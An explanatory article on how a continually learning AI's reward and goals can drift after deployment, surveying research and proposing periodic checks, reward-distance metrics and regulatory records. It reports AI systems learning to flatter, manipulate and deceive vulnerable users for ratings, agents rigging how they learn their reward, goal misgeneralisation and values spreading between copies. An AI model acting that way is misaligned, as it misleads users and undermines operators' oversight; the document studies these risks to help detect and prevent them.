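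The total reward gives little warning of the change. An assistant that always chose the higher-scoring answer would earn 0.84 at launch, 0.76 at the flip and 0.825 in week 8, which looks like a dip and a recovery on a graph. Behaviour may also lag behind the weights. Training begins to favour flattery in the fourth week, but a language model's habits change gradually, so most customers might still get candid answers for a while.

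### What a feature responds to

A feature can keep its name and weight while the meaning of its scores changes. This could happen in SARM if its lower layers kept training, and the operator would then see a different score for the same text.

A change like this can flip the assistant's preference by itself. Suppose the truth score also learns from customers, who can't tell whether the plan will handle several calls, and it slowly rises for confident reassurance. At the launch weights, the flattering answer earns 0.60 plus 0.40 times its truth score, and it overtakes the candid answer once that score passes 0.6, even though the operator's listed weights are still 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

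### The value function

*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory post on AI alignment, describes how a value function trained on human feedback could lose a preference for honesty, or never acquire one. Its example is a chatbot whose value function can draw on the chatbot's internal model of the world. The value function might learn to predict a low reward whenever a reply contradicts what the chatbot believes. But each time a lie goes unnoticed, the reward is higher than predicted, and training weakens that association. A value function that compares replies with what the *user* believes would be about as simple and predict rewards better, so training would tend to favour it.

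This is a toy analysis. As the post acknowledges, today's language models have no such separate component, and they start from human text, which probably helps make them mostly nice. If the support assistant did have one value function per feature, its predictions for truth would stay high in conversations where customers believed something false, and an operator could discover that only by checking the facts separately.

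Value predictions can also be out of date. A value function that stored only totals at launch would still rate the opening question at 0.756 and the compliment at 0.648 in week 8, when the new weights put them at 0.576 and 0.743. Its operator would see a preference for the question even though the new reward favors the compliment.

### The policy

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. If the support assistant flattered only 2% of its customers, its average truth score would fall from 1 to 0.986, so an operator would need to look at groups of customers separately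 to see the change.

A policy's behavior can also change during one long session, without any update to its weights. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that set one value against another, such as efficiency against security, and recorded which instructions they broke over time. The agents were more likely to abandon instructions that went against strongly held values such as security and privacy. The paper names accumulated context as one of three likely factors, so an operator who tested only fresh sessions could miss this drift.

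Network updates can gradually make a model's behaviour less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model by having it write and solve its own coding tasks. They measured its safety every 10 steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline. They report that self-training can reduce safety even when the data contains nothing explicitly harmful.

### Written memory

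Memory can change behaviour much more suddenly. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund in the previous ten rounds and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the collapse precisely, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs. The memory accurately recorded that the customer was satisfied, so an operator could have read it without noticing a problem.

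In a larger test, the researchers wrote past experiences by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without these memories. With them, even leading models harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases by choosing actions that had earned good feedback in the past. This is good evidence that misleading experience can change an agent's choices, but because the memories were handwritten, it is weak evidence about how often real deployments produce such experience.

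Memories of ordinary work can also make an agent less safe. The share of harmful coding requests that one coding agent refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when it summarised strategies from its past tasks. Telling it to treat memories as references rather than rules raised the figure only to 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that agents became less safe as they accumulated experience, even though their networks stayed fixed. These included household agents that had practised only on harmless tasks.

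How well an agent learns from memory also depends on the feedback it receives. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that receive confirmation when they succeed at a task and the verified sequence of correct actions when they fail. It deliberately excludes noisy feedback, such as when a support customer confirms that everything is fine before making the second video call.

### Three pathways to changed goals

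*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani and colleagues, 2026), a sequence of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, describes three ways in which learning after release could change an agent's goals: loss of developers' control over generalisation, value systematisation, and spread between copies. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, explains them in detail and says the list may be incomplete.

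#### Loss of control over generalisation

Before release, developers can choose training tasks that don't teach bad habits. After release, an agent learns from whatever work its customers give it, and becomes more like an agent that scores well at that work. The post supports this partly by analogy with people who bill by the hour, who can become less honest about their time, and salespeople, who often get better at manipulating others. It also cites an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. Another concern is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.

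A system can change even if its work doesn't reward anything bad. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that talks to security researchers. The researchers have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, but over six months the assistant learns more about exploiting them than it knew when its developers tested it.

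Subramani and colleagues don't expect every workplace to encourage misbehaviour. They are cautiously optimistic about character training, which tries to give a model stable dispositions, and suggest that developers could repeat a little of it before each redeployment. In the one direct test of a similar repair, Shao and colleagues gave a small model brief safety training after self-training. This raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the rate before self-training.

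#### Value systematisation

AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Some people do this when they move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism, which makes welfare the only thing that matters in itself. A customer support assistant might note in its memory that solving problems, telling the truth and winning approval are all ways of satisfying customers. If it then adopted customer satisfaction as its only aim, it would have no reason to tell customers truths that dissatisfied them.

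Subramani and colleagues expect reflection on goals to trigger this process. An agent might reflect because its goals conflict, its developers ask it to, or it meets a situation where human preferences are unclear. It might also change its understanding of the world. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that there is no sharp boundary between a person's future self and other people, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one and not at all about the other. Earlier language models lost such conclusions when a chat ended, but an agent with lasting memory can keep them.

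Support for this pathway comes from argument and human examples, not experiments with deployed agents. Subramani and colleagues say several other researchers disagree with them about it. They also find it unclear whether an agent that questions its subgoals would go on to question its highest aims, and they think some systematisation would be desirable.

#### Spread between copies

So far, chatbot personas have needed people to spread them. The post cites Adele Lopez's account of personas that get users to share "seed prompts", which help other people call up the same persona. Shared memories or network updates would let one copy influence another directly. Alex Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because it gives a copy a reason to pass on its values. The pathways could combine if an agent picked up a bad goal at work, made it more general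 through reflection and then passed it on.

Readable memory helps operators notice this, but it also makes copying easier, since an agent could reproduce its personality from a few text files. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about shared memories that nobody can read. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose updates are unbounded and unreadable, though competition could change that, and companies might use such agents internally.

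Measuring each copy separately may not be enough. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies of language-model personas with assigned values. It compares each persona's values in its first two conversations with those in its whole history. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% of personas drifted by the stricter measure, but the simulations could still distort the distribution of values across the population. Personas that should have been balanced between survival and self-expression often ended up closer to survival. These personas were playing assigned roles, so the result is only indirect evidence about copies that learn.

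### Freezing features or updating them

An operator could try to prevent drift in a feature by freezing the network that scores it, but a frozen feature can't learn new facts. Suppose the internet company doubles the speed of its cheapest plan in week 5, so the plan can now handle several video calls. A frozen truth feature still gives 0.3 to a reply that says so, because it learned from examples in which the plan was too slow. An updated feature could learn about the faster plan, but if it learns from customers' ratings, it can also learn to reward what customers like to hear.

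*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) examines whether developers should let an AGI keep learning what to want. The brain-like AGI Byrnes has in mind uses one algorithm to learn about the world and another to learn what to want. It needs the first to get anything important done, but developers could limit the second. If they let the second run, the AGI's desires fit the reward ever more closely, including the reward's mistakes. If they stop it, what the AGI ends up wanting depends on which desires it happened to acquire before the stop, and on concepts whose meaning keeps shifting as it learns about the world.

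Stopping early enough to avoid the reward's mistakes may be impossible. Byrnes thinks an AGI would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because the first is directly connected to other people's visible annoyance. He is more interested in selective updates. He suggests that encounters with people who are physically present shape human compassion, which then extends to absent people without being updated on those cases. The support assistant's operators could do something similar by letting the truth feature learn only from answers that technicians have checked against measurements of the customer's line. It would then learn about the faster plan without learning from flattered customers, but it could still be wrong about the kinds of answer that technicians never check.

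Byrnes offers no general solution, and people disagree about whether frozen concepts would lead to catastrophe or a gradual decline. He leans towards catastrophe, but admits that he has no crisp argument for it. One reader objected that Claude models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection, and replied that strange scenarios are common in the science fiction that such models train on, so they are more familiar than they look.

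### Signs that a preference has reached an edge case

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that software could detect when an AGI's learned preferences no longer apply clearly. He suggests four signs:

- A thought assessor (one of the separate value functions described earlier) becomes very uncertain. The concept bottleneck model already reports a variance for each score, which could serve this purpose.
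- Different assessors diverge in new and unexpected ways. In the support assistant, this could happen if "problem solved" and "statements true" had always risen together and suddenly moved apart.
- The reward prediction error keeps switching between positive and negative as the AGI considers different aspects of the same plan, much as a person feels torn.
- The AGI's model of the world settles on an interpretation that it had considered very improbable, which suggests confusion.

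These signs relate to unusual situations, so someone watching for them could easily miss the assistant's eight-week drift, during which every customer's question was ordinary and only the weights changed.

Byrnes has no good answer to what the AGI should do when a plan triggers a warning. Developers could make it reject every such plan, which is safe in most settings but might leave it unable to act. He expects they would then make it less cautious until it became useful, and nobody would know whether the remaining caution was enough.

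### Influencing what the system learns to value

The support assistant's weights drifted without any plan. An agent that plans ahead may have an incentive to influence how it learns its reward, as well as to block its operators' corrections. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The first parent the child asks will recommend a career, and the child will adopt it. Banking is worth 10 to a child who adopts it, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who adopts medicine. A child who knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine can choose the reward by choosing which parent to ask first.

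They call such a learning process riggable. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the agent has learned reward function R after that history. The expected reward function under policy π is

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R.

The process is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every policy, whatever has already happened. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. An example is a child learning from parents who always agree. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can be influenceable if the set of possible environments is too small.

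The weaker condition still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each colour's victory still has a 50% chance of becoming the goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent gains by swapping because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

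Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid world, where each step cost 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the agent did | Reward it expected | True reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, though it knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
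| Each of the four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent knew what its parents would say but avoided asking, because the answer would have committed it to the less rewarding career.

Their remedy is to have the agent learn from what would have happened without its influence. For example, an agent whose reward depends on a note someone will write an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its reward instead depends on what that person would have written had they never turned it on. Agents that learned this way in the grid world achieved the best possible results in the table.

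A support assistant that planned ahead could have a similar incentive if it chose when to ask for ratings. Suppose immediate ratings would move its weights to (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), while ratings given a week later would leave the launch weights in place. The best answer would score 0.93 under the first set and 0.84 under the second, so the assistant would ask immediately. Operators could approximate the remedy by letting the unchanged launch version serve a random group of customers and learning the weights only from their ratings. The updated assistant could not affect those ratings unless it also reached those customers, but the weights would reflect reactions to the old version's answers.

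Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with the regular updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend and with Byrnes's wish to steer an AI in real time. To avoid the conflict, developers would have to define in advance exactly what counts as evidence about the reward, including what it means to "ask a parent".

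## Periodic checks of reward features after deployment

In a periodic check, operators compare a learning system's current reward with the one it had at release. The support assistant's operators might do this every Monday. They would need a saved copy of the launch version, a probe set (a fixed collection of test cases kept out of training) and limits they chose before seeing any results.

### The procedure

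A full check has six steps:

1. At release, record a baseline. Save the reward function, the policy and any written memory, and score the probe set several times to learn how much the readings vary when nothing has changed.
2. At each check, score the probe set again with the current reward function. The answers in it are fixed texts, so if their scores move, the reward itself has changed.
3. Read the feature weights if the system stores them. If they are hidden inside a neural network, estimate them by regression, as Revel and colleagues did.
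4. Retest what each feature responds to, using edited answers and some new cases.
5. Compare each reading with its limit.
6. Continue, investigate, roll back or stop.

Periodic checks need to do more than read the weights, because the truth feature could learn to score confident reassurance as true while the listed weights stayed the same. Comparing an answer's reward before and after an edit would reveal the change. Correcting the false claim in the flattering answer adds 0.28 to the reward at launch, but only 0.16 once the truth feature scores the false version at 0.6.

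The operators also have to keep the probe set up to date. When the internet company doubles the speed of its cheapest plan, some answers that were false become true, and the operators have to relabel them. They should keep the old labels too, so they can tell a change in the facts from a change in the reward. They also have to keep transcripts of the checks out of the data the assistant learns from.

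Learning continues if every reading is within its limit. Operators should repeat the measurement if a reading is close to its limit, and pause learning to investigate if a reading is beyond it. If they roll back to a saved version, restoring only the reward may not be enough, because a policy that has trained on drifted weights keeps the behavior it learned. Operators should stop the system if they can't tell which saved version is sound, or if the check won't run.

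Researchers and companies have tried most of these parts separately. Cursor ran a set of tests on each new version of Composer before releasing it, but its account describes performance tests and no readings of separate reward features. Revel and colleagues measured feature imprints before and after one round of training. Shao and colleagues measured a model's safety every 10 training steps. Scheduled retests of what features mean, and rules for when a feature reading should trigger a rollback, are still proposals. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure on a product in use.

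### How soon a check would notice the drift

In the eight-week example, the approval weight rises by about 0.031 a week, and the assistant's reward begins to favour flattery after 3.15 weeks. If the operators could read the weights directly, they would see the rise in the first week. Suppose instead that they have to estimate the weights, and that the language model that grades the answers gives slightly different scores each time. For features that vary independently, the standard error of an estimated weight is roughly

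SE = σ / (s√n),

where σ is the random error in one reward, s is the spread of the feature's scores and n is the number of cases. With σ at 0.15, s at 0.5 and 100 cases, the standard error is 0.03. If the operators measured the baseline much more precisely, the estimated shift since launch has about the same error.

The alarm goes off when a feature's estimated weight shifts by more than 0.09 in either direction, which is three standard errors. If the true weight has not changed, this happens by chance in 0.27% of checks, so checking three features 52 times a year gives about 0.4 false alarms a year.

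| Week | Approval weight | Shift since launch | Chance that this check fires | Chance that any check has fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.031 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.063 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.094 | 55% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 88% | 96% |

With weekly checks, the expected reading first exceeds the limit in week 3, one day before the flip. It exceeds the limit so slightly that the check raises an alarm that week only about 55% of the time. Even counting alarms raised earlier by chance, the flip happens without warning in more than a third of cases. With checks every four weeks, the first reading comes about six days after the flip.

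Overlapping features make changes in a weight even harder to detect. If approval has a correlation of 0.9 with another feature, the standard error of its weight grows from 0.03 to about 0.07. An alarm set at three standard errors would then trigger at 0.21, which the approval weight doesn't reach until week 7.

The operators could score 400 cases each week instead of 100. This halves the standard error and lets them set the alarm threshold at 0.045, so the check in week 2 would raise the alarm 88% of the time. With less scoring, they could keep the weekly check at 100 cases and score another 400 the same day only if any weight seems to have moved by more than 0.06. They would then sound the alarm if the second measurement shows a shift of more than 0.045. When nothing has changed, this second method adds about seven measurements a year and gives a false alarm about once in fifty years. In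 the example, it raises the chance of an alarm by week 3 from 64% to 93%.

It also helps to track the margin that decides between the two answers, which is 0.7 times the weight on truth minus 0.8 times the weight on approval. The margin starts at 0.12 and falls by 0.038 a week. If the errors in the two weights are independent, an alarm set at three standard errors would fire in week 3 about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for an alarm on the approval weight alone. However, the operators would have to know in advance to compare these two kinds of answer.

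All these figures are based on the assumption that the errors are random and independent from week to week. If a grader underrates a new style of flattery at every check, adding cases or repeating measurements would not correct the error.

Monitoring more features also produces more false alarms. With limits at three standard errors, monitoring the scores of all 65,536 features in SARM-4B would produce about 177 false alarms at every check. Raising the limits to 5.3 standard errors would bring the rate back to 0.4 a year, but in the assistant's case it would delay the expected alarm from week 3 to week 6. Operators of such a model could monitor a few chosen features closely and set looser limits for the rest.

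### Small shifts that persist

A check that considers only the latest reading ignores evidence from earlier weeks. A cumulative-sum test, a method from industrial quality control, adds it up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + d_t − 0.015).

Here d_t is the estimated shift since launch at check t. The test subtracts 0.015, half a standard error, so that random errors don't accumulate, and the sum is kept at or above zero. A second sum tracks falls in the weight in the same way. With an alarm threshold of 0.143, the two sums together give false alarms about as often as the simple limit of 0.09.

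If the approval weight rises by 0.03 at the expense of truth and stays there, the candid answer's lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.075, and the rankings of closer pairs of answers may reverse. The simple limit has a 2.3% chance of detecting this shift in any week, so it takes 44 weeks on average. The cumulative sum grows by about 0.015 a week and detects the shift in about 10 weeks.

This test barely improves detection of the eight-week drift. Without measurement error, the sum would be 0.016, 0.064 and 0.1425 in the first three weeks, so it has only about an even chance of passing 0.143 by week 3. A weight that moves this fast soon exceeds the simple limit anyway. Operators can run both tests, but this causes more false alarms unless they widen the limits slightly.

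### Certifying an agent with a few questions

Operators don't need to estimate every weight if they only want to know whether the system still ranks options as they do. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest set of questions that can answer this. They compare such a set to a driving test that an examiner can write once and give to any driver.

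Under one definition, an agent is exactly aligned with a tester if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward function. A looser version allows the policy's value to fall short of the best achievable value by up to ε from any starting situation. A test for the looser version may also be allowed small rates of passing misaligned agents and failing aligned ones.

The exact test makes two main assumptions. The agent must be rational, meaning that it always takes an action with the highest value under some reward function. That reward must also be a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. If the agent's weights are w′, and μ(a) and μ(b) are the feature expectations that follow from the tester's best action a and a worse action b, then the agent must satisfy

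Σ w′_i [μ_i(a) − μ_i(b)] > 0.

Each situation has one such condition for every pair of a best action and a worse one. Most are redundant, because weights that satisfy a few of them also satisfy the others. Brown and colleagues remove the redundant conditions with linear programming, and the rest make up the test. The inequality has to be strict, because otherwise an agent whose weights are all zero would pass. Such an agent is indifferent between all actions, so any policy is optimal for it, including harmful ones.

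For the support assistant, choosing the candid answer over the flattering one requires 0.7w_true − 0.8w_approval > 0. A second question could compare the candid answer with one that is equally true and charms the customer but doesn't stop the calls from freezing. Choosing the candid answer here requires w_solved − 0.8w_approval > 0.

| Week | Candid over flattering | Candid over charming but useless | Result |
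|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.240 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.128 | Pass |
| 4 | −0.033 | 0.090 | Fail |

In week 3, the assistant passes the check one day before its preference flips. A pass applies only to the version tested, so operators have to retest a learning system after every update. They should also record the margins by which it passes, which decline for three weeks before the first failure.

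#### Ways of asking

In theory, the simplest method is to ask for the weights directly, which takes one question. If testers can only ask for the rewards of particular cases, they need at most one question per feature. At launch, the assistant's candid, flattering and effusive answers receive rewards of 0.84, 0.72 and 0.86. The effusive answer differs from the flattering one only in having 0.7 more approval, and its reward is 0.14 higher, so the weight on approval is 0.14/0.7 = 0.20. The difference between the candid and flattering rewards then gives a weight of 0.40 on truth, which leaves 0.40 for solving the problem. If the rewards contain random errors, testers need more cases and must estimate the weights by regression.

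A tester can also recover rewards from a value function by subtracting the discounted value of the next step from the value of the current action. This takes more questions, because the next step may have several possible outcomes. When none of these numbers is available, the tester can ask which of two complete courses of action the agent prefers, and each answer checks one condition.

Asking only which action the agent would take can't prove exact alignment, since the agent might choose differently the next time it faces the same situation. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three shortcuts for choosing which situations to ask about. The first picks situations where the best action is much better than the average one. The second uses a method that finds the most instructive examples for teaching a reward. The third picks the situations that the non-redundant conditions come from.

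#### Results

In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point on each ordinary square and 50 on each water square. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational agent. One checked that the agent preferred finishing to wandering, and the other that it preferred ordinary squares to water. In tests on many random grids, asking for weights or preferences gave perfect accuracy, and the shortcut based on teaching examples was nearly as accurate. The shortcut that picked high-stakes situations produced many redundant questions and needed careful tuning.

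The researchers then used a driving simulator to study the case where the tester can't state a reward function. Software presented a simulated person with pairs of drives to compare, inferred the person's weights and turned the comparisons into a test. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six of the 100 comparisons collected. Collecting more than 50 comparisons barely improved accuracy. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate, which is far too low for a certificate.

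Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can verify an agent with two questions in every environment that has the same situations and reward function, even if the available actions and their consequences differ. But their proof lets the tester build any environment and see the agent's entire policy in it with each question, which no operator can do with a customer-support assistant.

They defend the assumption of shared features by noting that features can be complicated, even the outputs of a neural network, and that robots can learn to ask about features they lack. The assumption of rationality is harder for a language model to meet, because it samples its answers and may not maximise any weighted sum. For the support assistant, the method is better justified when operators apply it to the reward function, whose preferences they can calculate, than when they apply it to the policy.

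### Distances between reward functions

Both the weight estimates and the short test depend on the named features. An operator can also compare the whole saved reward with the current one, including anything the named features leave out. Subtracting one set of scores from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the scores without changing the best policy. Reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the scores, even though the new rewards favour the opposite behaviour.

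Potential shaping also changes scores without changing the best policy. It gives the agent an advance for reaching a promising situation and takes it back when the agent moves on:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ(s) is the size of the advance in situation s. The assistant might receive a bonus when it obtains an order number and lose that bonus at the next step. Over a whole session, the gains and losses cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting situation.

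#### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both kinds of harmless change. It first removes any shaping by calculating

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for situations and actions drawn at random from distributions that the operator chooses. The distance then depends only on the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a set of test cases:

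D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent in this sense and 1 for exact opposites. If the assistant's operators score single answers, nothing follows an answer, so γ is 0 and the correction subtracts the average reward for each prompt. On a probe set where the three feature scores vary independently and equally, the distance from the launch reward is 0.10 in week 3 and 0.26 in week 8. The distance doesn't identify which feature is responsible, and a value of 0.10 doesn't indicate that the assistant is about to prefer flattery.

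Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising reward B when A is the right one is at most

16K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ).

‖R_A‖ is the typical size of reward A. K is at least 1 and grows when the best policies often visit cases that the test set rarely includes. With γ at 0.9, K at 1 and a distance of 0.10, the bound is 16 times the typical reward. An endless run of typical rewards is worth only 10 times that amount, so the bound guarantees very little at this distance.

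The distance predicted performance in their experiments. In one, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned reward functions by several methods, measured their distance from the true reward, and trained new agents on them. They also hand-designed a reward called Mirage that is correct everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The distances depend on whether the test cases come from an agent that moves at random, an expert, or a mixture.

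| Reward | Distance, random cases | Distance, expert cases | Distance, mixed cases | True return of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from expert behaviour | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked nearly perfect on the expert's cases because the expert never goes near the remote spot, but an agent trained on Mirage did far worse than the −5.2 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. A probe set drawn only from the assistant's current conversations could miss the same kind of error, so it should also include plausible conversations that are rare now.

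Gleave and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance repeatedly while the reward models were training, and it closely followed the loss in performance. This is the nearest published precedent for a periodic check by reward distance, although they knew the true reward. Yu and colleagues recommend such distances particularly for datasets that contain true rewards. The operators of a support assistant have only the launch version to compare with, so they could measure how much the reward has changed but not whether it is correct. They can still draw a limited conclusion because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality. If an audit put the launch reward within 0.05 of a trusted reference and today's reward is within 0.10 of the launch version, then today's is within 0.15 of the reference on the same test cases.

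#### Later distances

EPIC may compare rewards on pairs of situations that could never follow one another, where a learned reward's values can be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses knowledge of which situations can follow which to keep the comparison closer to realistic cases. DARD assumes that these dynamics won't change much after deployment, but for a support assistant they include customers' reactions, which may well change.

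Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticised both distances in *STARC*. They measured loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and showed that EPIC gives no upper bound on this loss. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC to within constant factors.

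One test of how well these distances predict loss in practice used 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 situations and four actions. The correlation with loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a simulated robot arm, however, a STARC distance that should have been 0 was about 0.90, probably because random errors in the estimate all add to the distance. The distance between the true reward and its opposite was 1.71, and the distances still ranked the rewards correctly. Operators would therefore need to measure the distance between two equivalent rewards first and set their limit above it.

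STARC also requires more computation, because removing the shaping exactly requires a value function. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider this somewhat self-defeating, since reward distances were meant to avoid computationally intensive learning. They address a different weakness of EPIC and DARD, which become unreliable when the test cases cover only a small part of what could happen. A grid with 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between squares, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square makes fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds correction terms for such gaps. They report that it performs better than the earlier distances in settings that include the game StarCraft II and hospital records. Data from conversations are even sparser, since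 almost no two conversations are alike.

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies EPIC to reward models that judge images, and finds that fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward in every environment tested. Here too, the true reward was available for comparison.

### Records and regulation

A later reviewer can't interpret a series of readings without knowing what the reward was meant to do and who changed it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, in which developers would state what a system optimises, why they chose that objective, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. They would update the document as the system and its use change. Gilbert and colleagues drafted examples for several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot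 3 and a film recommender.

They argue that a series of model cards, each describing a model at one point in time, wouldn't serve the same purpose. Model cards don't record why the designers chose a learning method, and users who reach a model through a fixed interface may not notice that it has changed. Reward Reports are voluntary and don't require anyone to divide the reward into features, but the assistant's operators could use one to record each Monday's readings and the reasons for any change of weights.

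#### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to run post-market monitoring. According to Agent Liability EU's unofficial guide, *EU AI Act · Article 72*, providers must systematically collect data on how the system performs in real use and feed them back into risk management. If a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as when an assistant flatters customers and then learns from their ratings. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes through learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

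According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's main high-risk duties, including those of Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The monitoring duty is in a different part of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists it as applicable to one group of these regulated products since 2 August 2026. It is unclear what such monitoring can establish before 2028, since its purpose is to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

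High-risk systems released before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, as Legal 500 explains. For a system that changes every few hours, someone will have to decide when learning counts as a significant design change. The Commission has been preparing guidelines on substantial modification and monitoring, according to a document published by IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments. An ordinary customer-support assistant would normally fall outside the high-risk categories.

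The Act requires technical documentation to state what a system is designed to optimise for, which is the closest it comes to addressing the reward. A provider could meet this requirement with a written description. The Act doesn't require named reward features, their weights or repeated measurements of them.

#### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek advance approval for changes through a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The methods cover data, retraining, performance criteria and how updates are released. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A change outside the plan generally needs a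 new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Makers choose whether to submit a plan, and the FDA doesn't ask for reward features in it. But a plan can already include limits set in advance. The maker of a device that learned from clinicians' ratings could add a rule against releasing an update if the estimated weight on clinicians' approval has risen by more than 0.09. The maker would also have to specify the probe set, the grader and the number of cases, because the same limit with a larger standard error would give many more false alarms.

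## What the checks can miss

Operators can check the reward to see which behaviour training will strengthen from now on, but the policy may already have learned to pursue something else. A good score can also stop being evidence of good behaviour when a system trains on the same features its operators read.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent's goal misgeneralises when the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward specifies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers later placed the coin at random, the agent still got past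 the obstacles but ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

An operator checking this reward would have found nothing wrong, because its one feature, "reached the coin", had an accurate name and a constant weight. But in the training levels, running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so nothing in training favoured seeking the coin. This resembles reward ambiguity, except that the reward is known and only the policy's goal is in doubt.

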